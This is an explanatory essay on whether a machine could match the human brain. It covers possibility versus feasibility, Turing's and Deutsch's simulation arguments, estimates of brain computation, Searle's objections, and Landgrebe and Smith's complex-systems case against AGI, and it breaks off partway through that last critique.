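# Is it certain that a machine can match the human brain, and is there a known way to build one?

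## The question and the glass mountain analogy

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that could do the range of intellectual work people do, instead of one task such as chess or translation. The usual argument that people can build one is that the human brain is a physical object that thinks, so it is a thinking machine, and if one machine can think, people can make another that does. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), an essay defending the view that AGI is impossible, sets out a version of this argument about computers, in which brains are physical systems, physical systems are computable, and therefore a computer can in principle do anything a brain does.

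In the blog post *An AI skeptic writes* (2008), the novelist Ken MacLeod published a friend's doubts about the whole field of AI, and readers debated them in the comments. One reader wrote that a materialist (someone who holds that minds are as physical as everything else) could not doubt that AI is possible, because the brain is a machine that produces a mind. Another replied that materialism could be valid and AI still impossible. The first reader thought AI was possible in principle, but doubted that any research then under way would contribute to it, and expected success either in the distant future or by luck.

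### Three meanings of "possible"

A machine is possible in principle if the laws of physics allow it, whether or not anyone can build it. It is feasible if people could build it with knowledge, time and resources they could realistically have. There is a path to it if somebody knows a sequence of steps that leads to the finished machine, and people can check each step as they go.

Turning lead into gold was physically possible long before anyone knew how to do it. The alchemists used furnaces and acids, which could not work because no chemical reaction changes the nucleus of an atom. Physicists have since made minute amounts of gold from other metals in particle accelerators, but producing it in quantity this way is still not feasible. One of MacLeod's readers compared AI research to alchemy, with fifty years of work and "still no gold". The reader meant this as discouragement, but the alchemists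 were right that one metal can become another.

If people know a path to the machine and have the resources to follow it, the machine is feasible, and if it is feasible, it is possible in principle. Neither implication holds in reverse. In *Ideas from philosophy I use to think about AI*, Masley keeps possibility separate from feasibility, arguing that the brain is a machine, so a machine that does everything a brain does is possible in principle. But Masley adds that the brain need not be a computer and that building its equal may be very far off.

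Something that is possible in principle can still be infeasible because it takes too many resources. A computer might reproduce a brain by simulating its physics, but Topper (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Possible?*, points out that an atom-level simulation would have to track trillions of trillions of atoms, far beyond any realistic amount of computing power. Such a simulation could therefore be possible even if nobody ever runs one. *Toward the Starting Line* (2017) raises the same concern about less extreme methods, which may also need prohibitive resources even where the theory is sound.

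Human intelligence may also be too limited to understand the brain. *Emotional control* (2011) describes a "complexity conundrum", in which an intelligence can only understand systems simpler than the brain that supports it. A more complex brain would understand more, but still not itself. The paper offers this as speculation, and it is hard to see how anyone could test it. If true, it would count against designing a mind from a full understanding of the brain, but much less against methods that don't need that understanding.

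Whether there is a known path depends on what people know at the time, so the answer can change while the physics stays the same. Erik Larson left open whether true AI is possible, but wrote in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that "The path exists only in our imaginations." Four years later specialists still disagreed. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported a survey of 475 AI researchers, of whom 76 percent thought that scaling up large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In *Foom & Doom 1*, a writer who shares that doubt guesses that over 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance see the same models as on a smooth path to machines beyond human ability. The figures describe different groups, and the survey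 question covered only making existing kinds of model larger, which is a narrower question than whether some kind of learning machine can reach AGI.

### Copying and matching

Matching a brain means reproducing only what it can do, whereas copying it means reproducing how it works. Aircraft are the standard example, since an airliner flies without feathers, flapping or muscle. In a comment on *Machine Learning to AI*, a post by the machine learning researcher John Langford, a reader applies this to neuroscience, saying that looking closely at neurons will help AI about as much as studying the structure of feathers helped people to fly.

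The example of flight also gives reason for caution, because engineers matched only the one ability of birds that they wanted. The novelist Charles Stross, in *dude you broke the future* (2018), wrote that the AI tools then arriving were no more like human intelligence "than a Boeing 737 is like a seagull". A 737 flies faster and carries more than a seagull, but it cannot land on a railing, feed itself from the sea or reproduce. Anyone who hopes to match the brain has to say which abilities count, and general intelligence requires a great many of them at once. In *AI?* (2008), Roger Schank, after decades in the field, still believed that people could create very intelligent machines, but no longer that those machines would be like us.

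Copying the brain may also take far more computation than matching it. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) reports an estimate that the inventor Ray Kurzweil published in 2005. Kurzweil assumed that neurons in the brain send each other about 10<sup>16</sup> signals a second and that modeling each signal takes 10<sup>3</sup> calculations, so a working copy would need 10<sup>19</sup> calculations a second. Kurzweil thought a thousandth of that, 10<sup>16</sup>, would be enough to match what each region of the brain does without modeling its parts. By these figures, according to the review, the hardware already exists. The figures are rough and cover only how powerful the computer must be. Working out what program to run is the harder half of the problem, and someone trying to match the brain rather than copy it has no original to take the program from.

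### What the machine would have to match

Here, human-level general intelligence means the ability to do, and to learn to do, the range of cognitive tasks that people can. The definition is provisional. It does not specify how well a machine must do these tasks or which people it must equal, and testing for it is a separate problem.

Human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, and argues that humans fail this condition. He cites an example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which involves the roughly one million nerve fibers that run from each eye to the brain. If a surgeon cut these fibers and reconnected them in a scrambled but fixed order, even in infancy, LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people do, although the signal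 would contain the same information. The brain is prepared to solve only some problems. Yampolskiy also imagines a company whose new human-level machine cannot multiply 317 by 913, and whose engineers explain that most people cannot do it either. A machine could therefore equal a person while falling well short of universal intelligence, and the argument from the brain is only about equaling a person.

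### Computers, brains and neural networks

A Turing machine is an abstract model of computation that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a finite number of internal states and an unlimited tape divided into squares. At each step it reads the symbol in one square. A fixed table of rules then determines, from that symbol and the current state, which symbol it writes, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can carry out the work of any other Turing machine whose description is on the tape. An ordinary computer is in effect a universal Turing machine with a limited tape. The result doesn't depend on the material. An article in The New Atlantis explains that one could build the same machine with magnetic marks on a tape or with colors painted on paper.

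This is why many people expect that silicon could do the work of brain tissue. It does not follow that a brain is a Turing machine. One of MacLeod's readers noted that a computer can calculate a satellite's orbit, but the satellite isn't calculating anything as it orbits. The same reader remarked that a brain recognizes what it sees too quickly for even a thousand nerve signals to follow one another. It must be doing many things at once, whereas a Turing machine does one thing at a time. A Turing machine can still imitate such a system by working through its parts in turn, though this takes longer.

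The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. A neuron gathers signals from other neurons and sends out electrical pulses at a varying rate, so it is more than an on-off switch. Neurons pass signals to each other at junctions called synapses, usually by releasing a chemical. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with use, and neuroscientists think much of learning consists of these changes.

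MIT Technology Review calls an artificial neural network "a much-simplified model" of neurons and synapses. Its units are numbers in a computer program. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable values called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple formula and passes the answer on. Training sets the weights. For each of a vast number of examples, the program compares the network's output with the desired output, works out how each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Engineers write the training procedure, but not the rules that the finished network follows. Since the training and the network both run on an ordinary computer, a Turing machine could do whatever a trained network does.

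### The glass mountain

Several European folk tales feature a glass mountain. In the Norwegian one, told in full in Nashville Public Library's *The Princess on the Glass Hill*, a king seats his daughter at the top and offers her in marriage to any man who can ride up. The horses slip as soon as they step onto the hill. The next day the riders roughen the horses' shoes, but the horses slip again.

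In this analogy, human-level general intelligence is the summit of a glass mountain. Everyone can see the summit because human brains are already there, but the sides are smooth and have no footholds. Seeing the summit does not show that a climber can reach it, and a climber who gets partway up and slides back to the bottom has learned nothing about the distance left.

The visible summit stands for possibility in principle, which the analogy concedes. The smoothness of the glass stands for the doubt about feasibility: perhaps no climber could get up with any equipment that people could make. The sliding back stands for the lack of a path. On a rock face, height gained measures progress because each ledge is a step that the climber can test, stand on and start from the next morning, but glass has no ledges. The mountain might still be climbable with the right equipment, even if nobody knows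 what that equipment is. In the same way, AGI could be feasible even though there is no path to it.

Computer chess is one episode in AI research that fits the analogy. Langford recalls that some people once believed a program able to beat the best humans at chess would teach researchers enough to create a general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but researchers did not learn enough from it to do that. They did learn that one method led only to chess, which is useful if there are few methods to try but of very little use if there are endlessly many.

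The analogy assumes that partial success provides no basis for further progress. Langford disagrees in the case of machine learning, which he says "fails well". He argues that a good way to divide a hard problem is into parts whose solutions are immediately useful, and that machine learning divides the problem of intelligence this way. Systems that fall short of intelligence still have industrial uses, so the work continues and the gains can add up. An objection on the roboticist Rodney Brooks's website makes a similar point against comparing AI to reaching the Moon. There is only empty space between the Earth and the Moon, but there are many interesting and useful things to build between present machines and human-level AI, and each may reveal something about what a mind is.

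Yampolskiy quotes a rival analogy from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared human abilities to a landscape and computer performance to water slowly flooding it. Arithmetic is in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination are on the peaks. The water does not slide back, and anyone can read its level. But the glass mountain analogy does not really deny that machines can be useful or that their performance can rise. Research could produce useful products without bringing machines any closer to matching the brain, and performance could stop rising before it reaches the hardest abilities. Evidence that progress on some abilities makes the remaining ones easier to reach would refute the analogy's assumption.

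Researchers can also misjudge which methods will work. According to MIT Technology Review, AI researchers in the 1980s had firmly concluded that neural networks were a dead end, and today's leading systems are neural networks. In the folk tales, too, climbers succeed with better means. In the Norwegian story, an unknown knight rides a third of the way up, then two thirds, then to the top, each time on a finer horse. The University of Colorado's *The Glass Mountain* summarizes a version in which a youth climbs with lynx claws fastened to his hands and feet, and an eagle carries him the rest of the way. These stories prove nothing about machines, but they point to a gap in the argument, because the earlier riders' failures were much weaker evidence that the hill couldn't be climbed than that their horses weren't good enough.

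### Four positions

People hold four main positions on this question. Some say that a machine equal to the brain must be possible, because the brain is a physical system and nothing in physics limits its abilities to living tissue. Others say that it is impossible. *Why machines will still not rule the world* argues that mathematics cannot adequately model systems like the brain, while the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues call such a machine impossible for different reasons, reported in ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible*. More cautious critics, including Larson, say that nobody has shown such a machine to be feasible and that AI research has no clear path to it. A fourth group says that learned systems have supplied the path. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* quotes an early form of this view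 from the researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2017 that people might now build a machine that replicates human behavior without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works.

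## The case that a machine equal to the brain must be possible

The researchers who gave artificial intelligence its name did not argue that a machine could match the brain. Their proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop adopted this as a "conjecture", and Brooks points out that it contains no argument that machines can do it. But an argument already existed. Turing had given a version of it in a radio talk in 1951, and with its assumptions spelled out it runs as follows:

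1. The brain is a physical system.
2. A computer can simulate such a system as accurately as needed.
3. A simulation of the brain that was accurate enough would have the brain's competence.
4. Therefore some computer, running a suitable program, could have human competence.

Competence here means only what a brain does with the information it receives, such as answering a question or steering a hand toward a cup. It does not include what the person feels while doing it.

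Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015), a blog post about the physicist David Deutsch's version of the argument, says the case could be made simply by noting that if a brain can think, a machine should be able to as well. But the existence of brains proves only that some arrangement of matter can think, not that a computer can, and reproducing that arrangement might just amount to growing a person. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) imagined engineers raising a complete human being from a single skin cell, and remarked that nobody would be inclined to call this constructing a thinking machine. To reach a conclusion about computers, the argument needs the premise about simulation.

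### Turing's argument from universality

In the radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing (1951) began from the universality of digital computers, meaning that a computer with the right program can replace any other calculating machine. It cannot replace a bulldozer, because a bulldozer moves earth rather than turning data into results. Turing argued that if the brain is a sort of machine whose job is more like a calculator's than a bulldozer's, then a suitably programmed digital computer will behave like a brain.

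Turing listed several assumptions that people could reasonably challenge. The brain's behavior must be predictable by calculation, at least in principle, and the astronomer Arthur Eddington had argued that the uncertainty in quantum mechanics rules this out. The computer must also be fast enough and have enough storage. Turing guessed that it would need to be at least a hundred times as large as the computer then running at Manchester. That machine stored about 165,000 binary digits, according to his 1950 paper, so a hundred times as much would be about two megabytes.

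Turing had already answered a related objection in 1950, that a digital computer cannot imitate the nervous system because the computer moves in separate steps while the nervous system varies continuously. A tiny difference in the signal reaching a neuron can make a large difference to the signal that leaves it. Turing replied with the example of a differential analyzer, a calculating machine that also works with continuous quantities and makes small errors. A digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyzer would print for the value of pi. But it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, giving 3.14 a probability of 0.55 and the others smaller ones, and an observer would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

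The same reply works against Eddington. A program with human competence has to respond as well as a person would, not predict what one particular person will do next. If chance plays a part in responding well, the program can use random numbers. The reply assumes that the brain's competence survives small disturbances. There is good evidence for this, since random events in living brains constantly shift the timing of nerve signals without thought breaking down.

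### From the Church-Turing thesis to a claim about physics

Writers often support the simulation premise by citing the Church-Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine can compute anything a person could compute by following a step-by-step procedure with pencil and paper. A brain may not be following a procedure at all, so the thesis alone does not show that a computer can simulate a brain.

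In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) proposed the stronger claim that a universal computer operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. This is now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. A simulation is perfect, in Deutsch's sense, if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish the computer from the system, even by comparing how often each result occurs. A computer operates by finite means if each step changes only a finite part of it, depends only on a finite part of it, and follows a rule that someone could write down in full.

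The principle does not follow from the thesis, because the laws of physics might allow things that no step-by-step procedure can do. Turing proved that no Turing machine can determine, for every program, whether the program will stop. Deutsch pointed out that a physical device that could do this would involve no contradiction. The Church-Turing thesis would remain true, since nobody could get the device's answers by following a procedure, but no Turing machine could simulate the device. Experimenters could test the theory behind the device, which would be wrong if a program stopped on an ordinary computer after the device had indicated that it never would.

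The principle fails for Turing machines in Newtonian physics. Quantities such as position vary continuously in that physics, so a system has as many possible states as a line has points. The possible inputs to a Turing machine are finite strings of symbols, which could all be put in a numbered list. The mathematician Georg Cantor proved that no numbered list can include every point on a line. Most states of the system therefore have no input that represents them exactly, and a Turing machine can only approximate what the system does.

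To solve this, Deutsch described a different machine, the universal quantum computer, and argued that it could perfectly simulate every real finite system, given what was then known about the forces of nature. It could do some tasks faster than any Turing machine, but it could not compute any additional functions. An ordinary computer can imitate it to any desired accuracy by multiplying large tables of numbers, although this may take impossibly long. If the principle is true, an ordinary computer could in theory simulate a brain, whether or not the brain uses quantum effects.

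Deutsch presented the principle as a claim about the world that evidence could overturn, and compared it to the conservation of energy. But no single experiment could refute it, because that would require checking that infinitely many programs all fail to simulate a particular system. Physicists can judge it only by whether their best-tested theories are consistent with it.

He was bolder in *Creative Blocks*, a 2012 essay for Aeon that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. He wrote that "AGI must be possible" because the known laws of physics imply that some program can emulate whatever those laws require objects to do, in as much detail as anyone likes, given enough time and memory. The 1985 paper supports the slightly weaker claim that the principle is consistent with known physics. Physicists do not yet have a complete set of laws, and some people have suggested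 that the brain uses undiscovered physics. Deutsch mentions this suggestion in his essay and says that he and most researchers in quantum computation find it implausible, but he does not give the reasons.

The argument about brains needs only the claim that a computer can simulate brain tissue well enough to preserve the brain's competence. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect, and the full principle doesn't have to hold for black holes or the early universe. Physicists have very thoroughly tested the laws that govern ordinary matter at the brain's temperature. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who hold that AGI is impossible, reject even this narrower claim.

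### Replacing neurons one at a time

The philosopher David Chalmers gave another version of the argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He argued that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that an emulation would be an AI. He concluded that there will be AI before long, by which he meant within centuries, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it. This conclusion is stronger than Turing's or Deutsch's because it relies on a forecast that emulating a brain will become feasible.

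Chalmers also discusses a thought experiment in which a machine gradually replaces a brain. A surgeon replaces one of a person's neurons with a tiny electronic device that responds to incoming signals exactly as the neuron did. The neighboring neurons therefore carry on as before, and so does the person. The surgeon then replaces the other neurons one by one until only devices remain. If no replacement changes what the person can do, the electronic brain at the end is as competent as the living one at the start.

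This reduces a question about the whole brain to a question about single cells. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) uses similar reasoning. A process inside a cell can affect how well the brain performs a task only if it affects the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals can therefore leave out most of the cell's chemistry.

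But neurons send more kinds of signals than the pulses that cross synapses. They also release gases and other chemicals that spread through the surrounding tissue, some connect through direct electrical junctions, and their electric fields may influence their neighbors. The brain also has about as many other cells as it has neurons, and these may contribute to its work. The device would also have to learn as a neuron does, including by growing new connections. A replacement that handled only the pulses might change the person slightly, and billions of slight changes could add up to a large one. The thought experiment is convincing only if each device is accurate enough to prevent this.

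Neuroscientists have had partial success in predicting what real neurons do. Carlsmith lists a 2017 model of cells in the primate retina that accounted for 80 percent of the explainable variation in their responses to natural images. The retina is unusually easy to study because researchers know its inputs and outputs. They do not know what task most circuits deeper in the brain perform, and they cannot record from all of a neuron's synapses at once. So nobody has yet shown that a model can replace a neuron in the human cortex, although these results give no reason to think it is impossible.

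### How much computing power the brain represents

If a computer can match the brain in principle, one can estimate how fast it would have to be. Langford does this by multiplication. The brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, each with about 10<sup>4</sup> connections, and each connection carries about 10<sup>2</sup> signals a second. If a computer needs one operation to model each signal, the total is

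10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>4</sup> × 10<sup>2</sup> = 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second.

Langford treats this as an upper limit. Carlsmith examined each factor and considers the signal rate far too high. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but doing so continuously would take too much energy. By one estimate, an average of 1.8 pulses a second per cortical neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Carlsmith therefore assumes 0.1 to 1 signal a second at each of 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, which gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals a second in total.

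The number of operations needed to model a signal is more controversial. In the simplest model, a signal raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which takes one addition. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations, to cover details this model omits, such as how a signal's effect rises and fades. This gives a range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. The top of the range equals Langford's figure only because a lower signal rate and more operations per signal cancel out. Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second is enough, and puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10<sup>21</sup> at under 10 percent.

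A single chip now reaches the middle of this range. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, can perform about 4.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 8-bit numbers, the precision Carlsmith guesses would be adequate. The table compares its peak speed with estimates Carlsmith gives or reports for models with different amounts of detail.

| What the model represents | Operations a second | B200 chips needed |
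|---|---|---|
| Signals, at 1 operation each | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> | 1 |
| Signals, at 100 operations each | 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> | 1 to 22 |
| Each neuron as a seven-layer artificial network | 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> | about 440,000 |
| The chemistry inside cells | 10<sup>25</sup> | about 2 billion |
| The random behavior of single molecules | 10<sup>43</sup> | about 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

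The machine would need memory as well as speed. At one byte per synapse, the brain's connection strengths would fill 100 to 1,000 terabytes. A B200 has less than 0.2 terabytes of memory, so storing them would take at least 500 chips, even if one chip could do all the arithmetic.

The main objection to the lower estimates is that a neuron does far more than one operation per signal. Signals arrive on branches called dendrites, which can combine and transform them before they reach the cell body. Dettmers (2015) compares a single neuron to a whole convolutional network, a kind of artificial neural network often used to recognize images. According to Carlsmith, this comparison leads to an estimate of about 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second for the brain.

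Beniaguev and colleagues tested the idea in 2020 by training artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. They needed a network with seven layers, which takes about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations a second to run. Multiplying by 10<sup>11</sup> neurons gives the figure in the third row of the table. When they removed the effect of one type of receptor from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough, so most of the difficulty came from that receptor. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) applied the same method to models of human and rat neurons. Networks of every depth tested predicted the human neuron less accurately than the rat neuron, so estimates based on rat neurons may be too low for people.

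These results count against the figure of one operation per signal, but they do not show that a machine needs 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second. Beniaguev and colleagues expected a smaller network to be able to do the same job. They were also trying to predict a neuron's voltage and the exact timing of its pulses, and a brain may not depend on either so precisely. Carlsmith adds that a system such as a hurricane can take a supercomputer to predict without being able to do what a supercomputer does.

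The tree-like branching of dendrites is also a reason to expect them to add little to the computation required, because it limits how many separate calculations they can perform. Carlsmith compares two simple models of a neuron with 1,000 inputs. One adds all the inputs together and applies a single formula, which takes 1,010 operations. The other divides the inputs among ten branches, each of which applies its own formula before the cell body combines the results. It takes 1,120 operations, only 11 percent more. But a model that had to recalculate every branch each millisecond, even when no signal arrived, could require hundreds of times more operations than the estimates based on signals.

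Much of the disagreement is about whether the goal is to copy the brain or to match its performance. At a workshop on brain emulation, most participants thought that copying a brain would require between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> operations a second, well above Carlsmith's range for matching its performance. A locust, for example, avoids collisions using a neuron whose chemistry and electrical behavior appear to carry out a few steps of arithmetic, including multiplication and a logarithm. A machine that only had to avoid collisions could do the arithmetic directly, without simulating the ions moving through the cell as a faithful copy would.

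The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raised a more basic doubt, which Topper reconstructs. A soap bubble settles into the shape with the smallest surface without calculating anything, just as a satellite orbits without calculating its path, but a computer needs a lot of computation to find that shape. If the brain produces intelligence in a similar way, we cannot infer from its existence how much computation a computer would need to do the same. This argument shook Topper, but he eventually rejected it because he decided that it depended on a confused idea of computation. Carlsmith's estimates do not assume that the brain computes, but they do assume that most of its physical detail makes no difference to its competence. If that is wrong, the lower rows of the table apply and the machine is possible only in principle.

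### Simulated storms and real answers

The philosopher John Searle objected in 1980 that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave them drenched, so nobody should expect a simulation of a mind to understand anything. He was disputing the premise that an accurate simulation of the brain would have what the brain has. Whether his objection succeeds depends on which property of the brain is in question. Wetness requires water, so a simulated storm is not wet. But a calculator that simulates another calculator displays a real sum, because whether a sum is correct does not depend on what the calculator is made of.

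Simulated competence produces real results. If a simulated engineer designs a bridge, people can build the bridge and drive across it. Searle grants this in his best-known example, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters and produces answers as good as a native speaker's. He argued that the person still understands no Chinese.

A simulation of a brain may lack consciousness, just as a simulation of water lacks wetness. Carlsmith explicitly leaves consciousness out of the definition of task performance, so a system could meet that definition whether or not it had any experiences. Chalmers argues that consciousness would also survive if a person's neurons were replaced with artificial ones, since otherwise it would have to fade or vanish at some point while the person went on behaving, and talking about their experiences, exactly as before.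 Many philosophers are not persuaded, but a machine can equal the brain in competence even if Chalmers is wrong.

One objection is that people need consciousness for some of what they do, such as writing a poem about grief. Turing considered a version of this from the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said that a machine would not equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing imagined questioning such a machine about its choice of words, and doubted that Jefferson would dismiss it if its answers were consistently good. More directly, if consciousness affects behavior by physical means, an accurate simulation of the brain would include those effects. If it affects behavior in some other way, the brain is not a purely physical system, and the argument's first premise is false.

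Searle also argued that people have always compared the mind to the latest technology, including steam engines and telegraph systems, and that the computer is just one more metaphor. Deutsch replied in a 2012 essay that the computer is different because it is universal. It can simulate both a steam engine and a telegraph, whereas a steam engine cannot be made to behave like a telegraph.

### How strong the conclusion is

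The conclusion is as certain as the two premises about simulation and competence. If competence means only the relation between a brain's inputs and outputs, it is hard to deny that an accurate simulation would have it, provided that the simulation runs fast enough and has suitable senses and a body, or substitutes for them. The premise that a computer can simulate the brain is empirical and less certain. Well-tested physics supports it, but nobody has proved it or demonstrated it with a human brain. We can therefore be highly confident that a machine equal to the brain is possible in principle, but saying that it must be possible is slightly too strong.

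The conclusion shows only that a suitable program exists, not that people can find it or build the machine. Turing admitted in 1950 that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his view that computers would one day imitate people well. In the radio talk a year later, he compared programming a computer to behave like a brain to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stranded on a desert island. The writer has too little paper, which corresponds to computer storage, and would not know what to put on it anyway. Engineers have since greatly increased the storage available.

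In 2012 Deutsch wrote that AGI must be possible but that the field had made no progress toward it in six decades. In a talk that Siskin summarizes in *Knowledge Creation and AI*, he called AGI inevitable but very hard, with no sign that it was imminent. These claims are compatible because the universality of computation guarantees at most that a program for AGI exists, and does not indicate how long it will take to find.

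## The case that it is impossible

The most detailed recent argument that no machine will ever match the human brain is in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, by Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Smith, a philosopher. They accept that everything obeys physical laws and that mental events are physical events in the brain, but they argue that people will never have the mathematics needed to reproduce the brain in a computer. They apply the same argument to animals, and hold that no engineer will ever build a machine with the general abilities of a crow.

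### The argument from complex systems

Slightly simplified, the argument has five steps:

1. To build a machine with human-level intelligence, engineers would have to reproduce the behavior of the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. To reproduce a system's behavior in software, they would need a mathematical model that predicts what the system will do.
3. Nobody can construct such a model of a complex system.
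4. The brain and nervous system form a complex system.
5. Therefore nobody can build a machine with human-level intelligence.

A system can be complicated without being complex in this sense. Engineers can predict the behavior of even a very complicated mechanical clock from equations. A complex system, such as an organism, gains new parts and new kinds of interaction as it develops. Its parts affect one another in different ways, and several physical forces act on them at once. Energy flows in from outside, the boundary with the surroundings shifts, and tiny differences can grow into large ones. Complex systems are also non-ergodic, a property central to the argument of *Why machines will still not rule the world*.

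Faster computers would make no difference, because a computer executes an algorithm and an algorithm implements a mathematical model. Without an adequate model of the brain, even a computer with unlimited power would have nothing suitable to run. Landgrebe and Smith are confident that this holds for every kind of AI program, including kinds not yet invented. They add that their opponents could use the argument as a guide to the obstacles to overcome.

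### Ergodicity and machine learning

A process is ergodic if the average over one history, followed for long enough, equals the average over all possible histories. In a sealed bottle of water at rest, a single molecule eventually spends equal time in every part of the bottle, so watching it for long enough would give the same averages as a snapshot of all the molecules. In a non-ergodic process, the two averages differ, or the average over one history never settles on a value.

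*Why machines will still not rule the world* illustrates this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player has an equal chance of winning, which multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5, and of losing, which multiplies it by 0.6. Averaged over many players, the growth factor for a round is

(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05,

a gain of 5 percent. But a player who keeps going will win only about half the rounds, and one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The growth factor for a round is then

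√0.9 ≈ 0.949,

a loss of about 5 percent. The table follows players who each start with $100.

| Rounds played | Average wealth of all players | Wealth of the median player |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90.00 |
| 10 | $162.89 | $59.05 |
| 100 | about $13,150 | $0.52 |

A few players with many wins become rich enough to pull the average up. After 100 rounds, only about one player in seven has more than the original $100.

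The same essay applies the idea to machine learning. Training reduces a network's average error on a set of examples. That average reliably predicts future error only if future cases come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case turns up as often as it did in the examples. The essay argues that human behavior and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so later conditions will always include cases the training data did not cover, and good results in training would not guarantee good performance later. The book likewise argues that nobody can collect a representative sample of human dialogue to train a network on.

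But a non-ergodic process can be easy to predict. Suppose someone chooses at random between a coin with two heads and a coin with two tails, then tosses the chosen coin forever. Any one history is all heads or all tails, while the average over the possible histories is half heads, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet a single toss reveals every later result. Peters's gamble is also non-ergodic, and two numbers and a probability describe it completely. The essay warns against generalizing from the gamble because, it says, real complex systems lack its regularity. In that case, the lack of regularity prevents prediction, rather than non-ergodicity itself. Irregularity is a matter of degree, since human language and behavior contain many recurring patterns.

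The absence of a guarantee also does not prove that a system will fail. The essay predicts that machines will be unable to cope with sequences of symbols that are not in their training data. But AI systems have proved long-open conjectures, and those proofs cannot have been in their training data. This counts against the prediction as stated, though it does not show that machines can handle an open social world, because mathematics has fixed rules.

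### Neural networks and the laws of physics

Supporters of neural networks often appeal to the universal approximation theorem, which several mathematicians proved in the late 1980s. With enough units, a network with one layer of units between its input and output can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired over a closed and bounded range of inputs. If intelligent behavior is a function from what a person perceives to what the person does, some network can approximate it.

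*Why machines will still not rule the world* describes three limits of this theorem. The theorem establishes that a suitable network exists, but not that training on a finite set of examples will find it. It covers a fixed function over a bounded range, but new kinds of situation keep appearing in nature. It also assumes there is a stable function to approximate, which may not exist if the process being modelled is non-ergodic.

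The point about training is correct, so the theorem cannot show that AGI is feasible. The other two limits are less persuasive. A function can take a person's whole past as part of its input, so it can account for people responding differently to the same words as they gain experience. The range of possible pasts is also bounded, because lives are finite and the senses deliver a limited amount of information each second.

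The essay also makes three objections to the argument from the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. First, the principle is a conjecture, and the essay argues that modern physics does not support it, because physicists have good models mainly of artificial or highly idealized situations. Second, a simulation would have to specify the state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles in the brain, the mathematical expression that governs how they change, and the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody can measure all this. Third, an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system and would not predict the open world around it.

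The principle is a conjecture, but that matters little here because the argument about brains relies only on the part that covers brain tissue. The objection about measurement is a strong reason to doubt that anyone will copy a brain particle by particle, but it concerns what people can find out rather than what physics allows. The essay explicitly does not claim that a complex system's behavior would be uncomputable if someone knew its equations and starting state, and it describes simulation in principle as compatible with its thesis. It therefore argues that a machine equal to the brain will never be feasible, which is a weaker claim than "impossible" suggests. A living brain cannot predict the open world either, and a simulation that coped with it as well as the original person would have human competence.

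### Whether a model could ever exist

The argument depends most heavily on its third step, that nobody can construct an adequate model of a complex system. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, notes that this could mean either that people know of no method for modeling such systems or that no such method is possible. Landgrebe and Smith need the second, stronger claim, but Rapaport, an AI researcher at the same university as Smith, argues that they provide evidence only for the first.

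They do say they mean the stronger claim. Their book distinguishes what present technology cannot do, what the laws of physics forbid and what mathematics rules out, and it mainly uses "impossible" in the last sense. One of its examples is Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. The proof covers every program anyone could write, because it derives a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the book, which instead goes through existing methods and explains why each one fails.

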